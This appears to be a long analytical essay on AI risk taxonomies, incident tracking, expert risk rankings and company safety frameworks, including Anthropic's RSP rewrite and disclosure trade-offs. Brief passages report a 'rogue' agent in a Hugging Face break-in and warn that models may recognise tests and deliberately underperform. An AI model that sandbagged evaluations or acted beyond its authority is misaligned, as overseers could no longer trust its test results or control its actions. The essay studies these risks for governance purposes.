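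An earlier version of the study by Slattery and colleagues, which covered 65 frameworks, reports the share of frameworks that mention each subdomain. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of frameworks, loss of privacy in 59%, and weapons and cyberattacks in 57%. Competition between developers (21%), systems that work worse for some groups (17%) and pollution of the information ecosystem (16%) appeared much less often.

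Broad headings hide many of these gaps. In the same version, 76% of frameworks had something on socioeconomic and environmental harm, yet no subdomain under that domain appeared in more than 41%. A framework that mentions only the electricity used by data centres counts as covering the whole domain.

A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since many of these frameworks deal only with language models or generative AI. The scores also can't account for a risk that all the frameworks missed, because the MIT team built its 24 subdomains from the same frameworks it was measuring.

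Real incidents offer a partial check. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports from the public AI Incident Database into the MIT domains. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the number in each domain for the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June 2026. The table compares these counts with each domain's share of the risks in the 65-framework version of the repository.

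| Domain | Share of published risks | Incidents | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 24 | 2% |

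The two columns of percentages shouldn't match exactly, because a framework lists fraud once however often it happens, while the database can gain a report for each case. But the difference is too big to ignore for socioeconomic and environmental harm, which is the second-largest domain in the literature and the smallest in the incident data.

Laws and policies also cover some risks less than others. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to match more than 950 governance documents to the MIT taxonomy. The best-covered subdomains were governance failure, security weaknesses and lack of transparency. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. The initiative suggests that these differences may reflect how mature each topic is in policy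 debates and whether technical or legal tools for it already exist.

### Whether two people choose the same category

Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into "accident" and "misuse" and agree on 80 of them. If each uses both labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 by guessing. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

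The correction for chance matters because two people can agree on 80% of incidents and still do worse than chance. If each labels 90 of the 100 incidents misuse and the other 10 accidents, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Agreeing on 80 gives a kappa of about −0.11, and it means they didn't agree on a single accident.

For ordered scales, such as severity from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty for a gap of three levels is nine times the penalty for a gap of one.

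Nobody has tested the MIT repository in this way. One reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues say they have not checked whether outsiders would sort new risks reliably. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the Incident Tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents and classified them independently, following the same instructions. Their weighted kappa for the EU AI Act's risk levels was 0.56, which is "moderate" agreement by the usual convention. They often disagreed about the severity of harm, where their kappa was 0.31, or only "fair".

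The reviewers then settled their differences, and the team compared the labels from eight language models with the agreed labels. Several models did at least as well as the humans on domain, cause and severity. On the EU risk levels, four models agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. The team asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the disagreements and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on every taxonomy.

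That result is encouraging, but the test covered only ten incidents, so reclassifying one changes the agreement on a label by ten percentage points. The team also tested the clarifications on the same incidents it had used to write them, though it plans to set aside others for checking.

The comparison also favours the models. The test compared the reviewers with each other, but compared the models with the labels the reviewers had settled on together. If the reviewers and a model each answered yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, two reviewers would agree with each other in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), while the model would match a correct consensus in 80%.

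The MIT AI Incident Tracker has since grown to about 1,600 incidents. It now rates 13 kinds of harm, up from ten in the pilot, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The three new kinds are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, and one incident can count under several types. The reports are voluntary and vary in quality, so the sample is biased to some degree. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says that a systematic validation study is not yet complete and advises readers to treat trends as indicative.

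Other studies report similar results. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. This makes sense, because news reports usually make clear who was hurt but often leave readers to guess the technical cause. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested ratings of injuries involving autonomous vehicles. Pairs of humans averaged a kappa of 0.56, and pairs of a human and a language model averaged 0.69. Each average comes from only a handful of pairs, too few to show that the model was really better.

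For now, counts of incidents by type of harm deserve more trust than counts by cause, and severity ratings deserve the least.

### Which risks experts put first

A taxonomy that covers risks well and sorts them consistently still doesn't show which ones to deal with first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put that question to 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their ratings. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

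The experts rated only the MIT subdomains they knew about, so each subdomain had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming the world continues as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

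These five risks had the highest average severity in the business-as-usual case:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
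| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the table means very little, since 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% named it, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have got if people had picked at random. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, and disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. When rating severity, the experts differed most about how likely catastrophe was. They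 agreed more about who is exposed, at least at the extremes, and usually judged users and the general public most vulnerable.

These estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They mention forecasting tournaments that gave odds of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although those were for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss met the survey's threshold, and the financial loss is a much lower bar.

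The taxonomy affected the results. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so one scenario could raise two of the top scores. The survey suited AI welfare poorly because none of its ten types of harm allowed for an AI system as the victim, and the experts had to adapt a column about human rights. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgment on AI welfare.

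Incident data can also suggest priorities. Giudici and colleagues found that severity was most unevenly spread across incidents for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. They say only that these harms may deserve a closer look. That caution is appropriate because the two human reviewers agreed poorly on severity.

Concentration of power shows how much the choice of evidence matters. It is near the top of both expert rankings but near the bottom in governance documents. Its domain has 24 recorded incidents, so a government that set its priorities by counting incidents would give it little attention.

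### Does a list narrow people's attention?

One general objection to taxonomies is that people who work from a list look for what is on it, especially what they can measure. Company practice provides some evidence for this. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frontier safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do. They pay less attention to how a model is set up, who can access it and what it connects to, which also determine how dangerous it is. This may be partly because abilities are comparatively easy to test.

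Defenders of taxonomies can answer that people without a list have blind spots too. A team that starts without one will probably think of whatever risks were recently in the news. With a long list, it can at least see the others, and also what a shorter list leaves out. Incident databases don't solve the problem because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they may over-represent events that got publicity, and they contain nothing that hasn't happened yet.

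The better answer is to use a list together with methods that don't depend on one. Ziosi and colleagues describe several from older safety engineering, along with interviews with experts and affected people. Here is how some of them might work for the companion chatbot and the widower who stopped playing cards:

- **HAZOP (hazard and operability study):** the team takes one feature at a time and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For the chatbot's memory, "no" might lead someone to ask what happens if an update wipes it and the companion no longer knows his late wife's name.
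- **SWIFT (structured what-if technique):** the team asks "what if" questions around prompts such as timing and amount. What if the company closes the service at a week's notice?
- **Fishbone analysis:** the team starts from a bad outcome, such as a man who no longer sees his friends, and works backwards through possible causes.
- **Scenario analysis:** the team extends current trends for the near future, and writes imaginary but credible stories about the more distant one.

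Grief after a software update might eventually get a place under "overreliance", but a tester who began with that heading could easily miss it.

These methods have limits, partly because engineers designed many of them for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, and a general-purpose model has neither. Ziosi and colleagues report a warning that fishbone analysis is poorly suited to competition between developers, because the causes involved feed back on each other. They also describe a newer adaptation that starts from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and traces routes from each to possible harm. They still list finding unprecedented dangers as an open problem.

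### Combinations and slow harms

Separate categories can also hide how risks combine. The 24 MIT subdomains form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, too many for anyone to write a threat model for each. Slattery and colleagues say their repository could not capture interactions between risks. A scammer who takes over a lonely man's AI companion account and asks him for money while posing as the companion exploits both his dependence and weak security. The fraud team and the team that studies dependence may both see the case as outside their job.

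Taxonomists can fix some of this by writing known combinations into definitions, as the MIT entry for overreliance does when it mentions criminals who exploit users' trust. Taxonomists can also let a case have several labels. The Incident Tracker's team suggests that in future a model could score how relevant each of the seven domains is to an incident, instead of choosing one. Neither change will reveal a combination that nobody has thought of, so the open-ended methods are still necessary.

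Most frameworks name slow, diffuse harms, but counting incidents misses many of them. In an older version of its data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* recorded no more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year. If a thousand firms each hire one fewer trainee, there is no event to report, though employment surveys could detect the decline. Until someone connects data like that to the taxonomy, a chart of incidents should mark this domain as "poorly measured" rather than show a reassuringly short bar.

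### Who decides whose harms count

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that taxonomies are not neutral, because institutions with their own incentives build them for particular purposes, and that the vocabulary affects which harms get priority and who has to answer for them. If people think of risk as something inside a model, managing it becomes a job for AI companies and technical experts, and questions about rights and compensation get less attention.

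Their main example is the Hugging Face break-in. Early coverage described a "rogue" agent and AI out of control. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, but still described several human decisions about design and configuration that had contributed to the break-in. A reader who knew only the headline category would look for a better-behaved model and might never ask who had approved the test.

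Someone chooses the categories in a taxonomy, and the choice has effects. This is true of every classification, including one based on human rights, which is the approach Domino and Weedon favour. Some taxonomies do cover present harms to people. Discrimination was the most widely covered subdomain in the 65 frameworks, ahead of weapons. But a category in an academic list doesn't oblige anybody to do anything. The lists that can delay a release are the main developers' safety frameworks, and these have no threshold for discrimination.

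A company can be responsible for repairing a harm without being the one who decides whether it counts, so developers need not take the lead just because they may be best placed to fix the problems. Most of the Delphi experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. The panel itself had a similar weakness, because specialists did the rating, while the people they judged most vulnerable were ordinary users and the public. Some 79% of the panel's members also came from Europe or North America. Ziosi and colleagues report that many standards call for involving affected people, but methods for doing so are still limited or little used.

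Domino and Weedon are right that whoever writes the list has influence. This is a reason to involve a wider range of people in writing each taxonomy and to state its purpose, but not to stop classifying. Without categories, it would be harder to prove that a company had ignored a type of harm.

### What would count as failure

People who maintain a taxonomy should say in advance what would persuade them that it had failed. The most natural sign is a rising share of incidents that fit no category, but the data can only show this if "none of these" is a permitted answer. All 1,498 incidents in the tracker's June data are assigned one of the seven domains, so the domain column cannot show such a rise.

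*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a better method, in which three language models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 types of security weakness or marked them as out of scope. A biased hiring tool is correctly out of scope because the list covers weaknesses in language models. An incident that doesn't fit a taxonomy should count against it only if the incident falls within the taxonomy's declared subject.

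The share of reports that fit no category also depends on the mix of reports. That collection has 6,297 security notices and 342 incidents drawn mostly from news of wider harms. Suppose 2% of the notices and half of the incidents fit no category, or about 4.5% of all reports. If the number of incidents doubled, the figure would rise to about 6.7%, even though the taxonomy had got no worse. A fair test would compare similar reports from year to year.

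Another sign of failure is that trained people still sort the same incidents differently after several rounds of clarification. In that case, the categories probably don't correspond to differences visible in the evidence. The three-model study flags cases where its classifiers could not agree, and a growing number of those would be a good reason to redraw the boundaries.

A taxonomy can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The Hugging Face break-in could fit several subdomains, so it would never count as a misfit, but coders could still disagree about where it belongs. A falling share of misfits also doesn't always mean that coverage has improved, because coders who dislike leaving a case unsorted may stretch a category to fit it. A second team could check for this by re-sorting a sample of old cases using the original definitions.

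## Arguments for publishing risk taxonomies

A company could classify the risks of its models in private and use the categories to decide what to test. There are four main arguments for publishing them. The first three are that publication could help outsiders hold the company to its commitments, compare it with its rivals, and learn from its work. The fourth, from legitimacy, is that people have a claim to know how others classify the dangers they face, even if knowing changes nothing. All four arguments require the company to publish its thresholds, promised safeguards and reasons too, because a list of headings such as "biological, cyber, autonomy" doesn't commit it to anything.

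### Accountability

The argument from accountability has three premises:

1. Outsiders can judge a company's conduct only against a stated standard.
2. A published framework states one.
3. If the company breaches it, someone will act.

People didn't need to read xAI's policies to object when Grok users made sexualised images of children, so the first premise is false if taken literally. But the argument depends only on the narrower claim that, without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its word or passed a point it used to call dangerous.

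Whether a framework states a standard depends on its wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most companies set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful, and hedge important promises with "may consider" or "as appropriate". No one can show that a company broke a promise that it "may" do something. OpenAI has one of the few measurable thresholds, for AI self-improvement, which is met when a generational improvement in models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

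The record on breaches is also poor. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, without the usual document describing the model's test results. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Outsiders could follow this because xAI had published the draft, but there is little sign that the company faced consequences beyond some bad publicity. California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

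### Did publication bind Anthropic?

A company can also avoid breaching its own standard by rewriting it first. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3 of the policy removed that language. It also moved the most demanding security measures, meant to stop states from stealing a model, from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

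In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He writes that outsiders saw the old levels as a way to constrain Anthropic, or at least to make it admit when it hadn't done what it said. Because Anthropic now judges its own safety arguments and can change the policy at any time, he reads the policy as a plan, useful only to people who trust the company.

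Anthropic's main defence was that slowing down alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. It also had a less familiar reason, which Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to reach that conclusion. Any strict standard that a company applies to itself has this problem.

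Williams and Freund write for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, though their views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to think Anthropic had chosen the best of three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, kept the pledge and used an escape clause when the time came, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They still think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

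The escape clause complicates the accusation that Anthropic broke its promise. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any competitor that was passing one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So a public footnote had made the pledge conditional for more than a year before the rewrite. Many people nevertheless believed the pledge was binding, which suggests that publishing a promise doesn't ensure that people understand it. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

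The rewrite also changed what Anthropic has to do at its threshold for automated research. The old policy set this threshold at a lower level of automation and promised an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes these goals as "ambitious but achievable", but not as hard commitments. A strong argument for safety is now a recommendation to the industry.

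Publication therefore did not bind Anthropic, but it made the change visible and gave the company a reason to defend it at length. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for two changes that Google DeepMind made to its framework in September 2025. One threshold for automated research had mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the new version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The researchers could identify these changes only because both versions were public.

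Visibility leads to accountability only if the company faces consequences, and so far they look small. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ and its first place. The loss of trust may matter more, but it is hard to measure. Critics can now cite Anthropic's own list of what the industry would need to do to keep the risks low. If the company falls short of that list, it can hardly claim that its safeguards are sufficient.

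### Comparison

The argument for comparing companies' risk taxonomies assumes that outsiders can match one company's categories to another's, that a gap in a document indicates a gap in the company's work, and that companies dislike looking worse than their rivals enough to fill that gap.

It is fairly easy to compare the categories of risk that companies cover. Google DeepMind, for example, was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four domains that Stelling and colleagues looked for, and Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks in version 3 without giving a reason. But it is much harder to find out why companies leave risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions.

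Researchers have tried to turn such comparisons into grades. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, each graded from A to F:

- **Effectiveness:** credibility (would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?) and robustness (would it still work if some assumptions or safeguards failed?).
- **Adherence:** feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which concern whether the company can and will do what it promises, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence.
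- **Assurance:** transparency and external scrutiny.

They advise against a single overall grade. An average can give a respectable grade to a plan that wouldn't work. Suppose a framework gets an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for the other five. If A is worth 5 points and F is worth 0, the average is 25 ÷ 7, or about 3.6, between a B and a C. One formula they suggest multiplies the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so this framework would get zero. The feasibility criterion also bears on Anthropic's rewrite, since a company that drops a pledge it can't keep could raise its feasibility grade but lower its credibility grade.

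Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The areas count equally, but the researchers set the weights within each area by their own judgement of importance. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%.

Scores for identifying risks ranged from 7% to 32%. OpenAI got 63% for coverage of known risks, but no company got more than 10% for looking for unknown ones. The choice of weights affects the ranking. Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point overall, but if identifying risks had counted double, OpenAI would have won 33.0% to 32.6%.

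The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026. Its index has 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares some of the results with those of Stelling and colleagues, who graded Anthropic's policy before the rewrite.

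| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, identifying risks | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, current harms | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | B− | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | C− | D− | 1.32 |
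| Z.ai | – | – | D− | C− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | C− | 0.87 |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | F | F | 0.33 |

Stelling and colleagues say openly that they grade companies' documents rather than their practice, so a company could set a threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. G42 came third with 24%, well ahead of several companies with more capable models. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Another possible explanation for G42's high score is that companies outside the five leading developers may find it easy to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Such companies got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

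The Future of Life Institute also considers conduct, including safety tests and reported incidents. xAI had a framework but got an F for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no framework and got a C−. Nine companies are too few to establish a pattern, and frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, not everyday harms. Still, these grades are a good reason not to treat a framework as evidence of careful behaviour.

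The index has its own biases. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, which the institute can't verify. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A careful company that disagreed with the statement would presumably lose credit. The institute also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, so the two studies' agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead is weaker confirmation than it seems.

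For now, the grades mostly reflect the quality of the documents. A specific document deserves some credit because it makes it possible to check conduct later, but somebody has to do the checking. Alaga and colleagues suggest audits in which independent experts see confidential material and interview staff. A high grade can't replace such an audit, though it would be a reasonable place to start one.

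There is also little evidence that companies improve because of their grades. SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, and Chow (2024) reported in *TIME* that xAI received the worst one. xAI published its draft framework four months later, but then weakened it. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" and later said only that it "may" do so. Between the institute's last two indexes, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta published a fuller framework and rose from sixth to fourth. Meta may have wanted a better grade or been preparing for new laws.

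Readers also can't track progress by comparing scores from different studies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon 58% in a review of company statements before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 18%. The two studies used different lists of practices, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean Amazon got worse.

### Learning

Publication could also help developers and lawmakers copy what works and correct what doesn't. Both groups have clearly copied from earlier frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, had published theirs by July 2024, and eight more companies had done so by the time of SaferAI's study. According to Williams and Freund, many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and the frameworks served as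 a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

Publication was only one cause. The eight later companies published their frameworks only after the pledges at the Seoul summit. Six other companies that made the pledge, including Mistral, had still not published one when SaferAI did its study. The later companies also didn't simply copy Anthropic. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes.

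It is less clear that companies copy the good parts. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI dedicated a workstream to finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Other companies didn't adopt this sensible idea, and OpenAI later dropped it. But exceptions based on what competitors do have become common. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one when SaferAI graded them, and Google DeepMind added one in September 2025. Like DeepSeek's relative tiers, such exceptions can lead other companies to lower their standards when one company does.

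Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. But OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's exceptions are older than Anthropic's rewrite, so they can't have come from it. The companies may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic's earlier footnote, or reached it independently because they faced the same competition.

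Defenders of publication can reply that bad ideas would also spread in private, since staff move between companies, and critics would then have no text to correct. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an early critique, predicted that the new policies would do harm by default and proposed building on established risk management instead, much as SaferAI's criteria now do. The EU Code requires developers to search for risks beyond the four it names, which addresses a gap that most companies left. The critics' influence on this requirement is hard to prove, but lawmakers seem to have been quicker than companies to correct the original model.

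### Legitimacy

Suppose the widower who gave up his card game has a daughter, and she asks the chatbot company why dependence has no threshold in its safety framework. If the company used OpenAI's published criteria, she could work out that the reason is probably that the harm builds up slowly and the company can change its product. She might reply that two lonely years are not reversible for a man of eighty. She could not make that objection if the company had kept its criteria private, because she would not know what reasoning to dispute.

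The argument from legitimacy starts from the premise that anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk owes them an explanation. How a company classifies risks affects how much protection people get, because a risk with a threshold gets tests and safeguards that other risks may not. So the explanation has to cover the classification. People can contest the classification only if they have the text, the reasons for it and somebody who is obliged to listen.

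A sceptic could answer that this is unworkable because advanced AI may endanger everyone, and a company can't negotiate with eight billion people, most of whom know little about pathogens or network security. Elected governments exist to settle such questions for them. This is a good argument against giving each person a veto, but the daughter is asking for reasons and a hearing. Governments also need the published text, as do the journalists and researchers who find problems that governments miss. Alaga and colleagues think governments should ultimately decide whether a framework is adequate, with help from academia and civil society.

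Some of the questions aren't technical. An expert can estimate the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, but expertise doesn't settle how large a chance is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies expressed the risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, puts numbers on severe harm but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Almost no company documented asking outsiders how much risk is acceptable. Most of the public therefore can't object to the probability of harm a company accepts, which is the most important number in the scheme.

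Publishing a taxonomy would let the daughter read it but would not ensure that anyone considered her objections. Critics used OpenAI's own criteria to challenge its removal of persuasion from its risk categories, and the company later listed manipulation only in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. A company that took her claim seriously would invite objections to its categories and publish its answers, even to the objections it rejected.

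She is entitled to know why dependence has no threshold and what level of risk the company accepts, but not to see the questions it uses to test whether a model can help make nerve gas.

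## Arguments for withholding, and partial disclosure

The case for secrecy depends on what a company would publish. A risk taxonomy comes with several kinds of information, and a good reason to withhold one may not apply to the others.

### What there is to publish

Suppose a company has a model that is good at breaking into computers. It could publish six things about the danger:

- the category name, "cyberattack"
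- the definition, which might include ransomware but leave out spam
- the threshold, such as getting into a well-defended company network without human help
- the threat model, for example a gang that enters a hospital through its billing software and locks the patient records
- the test results, say 7 successes on 20 practice networks
- the release decision, perhaps that only vetted security firms may use the model, with the reasons

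Companies and their critics raise five main objections to publishing, which apply to these six things unevenly:

| | Helps attackers | Lets people game the tests | Speeds up rivals | Creates legal exposure | Reassures too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category names | No | No | No | Hardly | Yes, if readers think the list is complete |
| Definitions | Rarely | No | No | A little | A little |
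| Thresholds | Rarely | A little | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if nobody can measure them |
| Threat models | Yes, if specific | No | Rarely | A little | Yes, if readers assume there are no others |
| Test results | Sometimes | Only if the questions come too | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes | Yes, if the tests are weak |
| Release decisions | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the reasons are missing |

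Knowing a category name such as "cyberattack" doesn't help anyone do much harm, so these objections give a company little reason to withhold its category names. Threat models and test results are harder to decide on, because they are sensitive but are also the information outsiders most need to judge a release decision.

### Help for attackers

An outline of a threat can be safe to publish even when the details would be dangerous. A threat model that included the name of the billing software and the flaw in it would be useful to the gang, but a general warning that criminals may attack hospitals would not.

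Anthropic partially disclosed its planned defences against theft in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it kept the description general to avoid weakening those defences. It still disclosed a good deal, including a plan to plant decoys such as fake model weights. Disclosing that decoys exist probably helps the company, because a thief then has to doubt every file he finds, but listing the fake files would help him avoid them.

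The strongest recent case for secrecy concerns cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses and told the US government about them. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Banks and governments can't replace their encryption quickly, so publishing a working attack could do enormous damage. The companies still disclosed that the weaknesses exist, and said they see no immediate threat to the public.

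The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but warns that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If she is right, secrecy only gives time for repairs. That is a reason to withhold details from the public, but not from the people who maintain the affected systems, because they need to know what to repair.

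### Tests that lose their value

Publishing test questions lets a developer train for them. Suppose a chatbot refuses 70% of dangerous requests that it has never seen, and a public test contains 100 such requests. If the developer trains it on half of them until it refuses them all, its expected score is

50 + (0.7 × 50) = 85.

Its failures on the test have fallen by half, from 30 to 15, but it may be no safer with any new request.

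Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, because a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice they are being tested more often than the company believes. Publishing the questions would make the tests easier to recognise.

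This is a good reason to hide the questions, but not the subject of the test, the number of questions, the scoring rule or how well human experts did. Letting the developer hold the secret questions is also a problem, because it has more reason than anyone to want a good score and, if it wrote the questions, it already knows them. An outside tester who holds the questions would be a better safeguard than a company that hides them from everyone else. Once a new set replaces an old one, the tester could publish the old questions so that others can judge whether they were any good.

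### Help for rivals

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with many passages removed at Anthropic's request. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked the company for the full version. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) argued in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers.

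A company may have both selfish and public-spirited motives for withholding methods that speed up AI progress. It loses money if competitors copy its methods. But if rapid AI progress is itself dangerous, sharing those methods could also make everyone less safe, especially if the least careful developer uses them. Both motives lead to the same redaction, and outsiders can't tell which one decided the matter. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, gave both when he defended the redactions.

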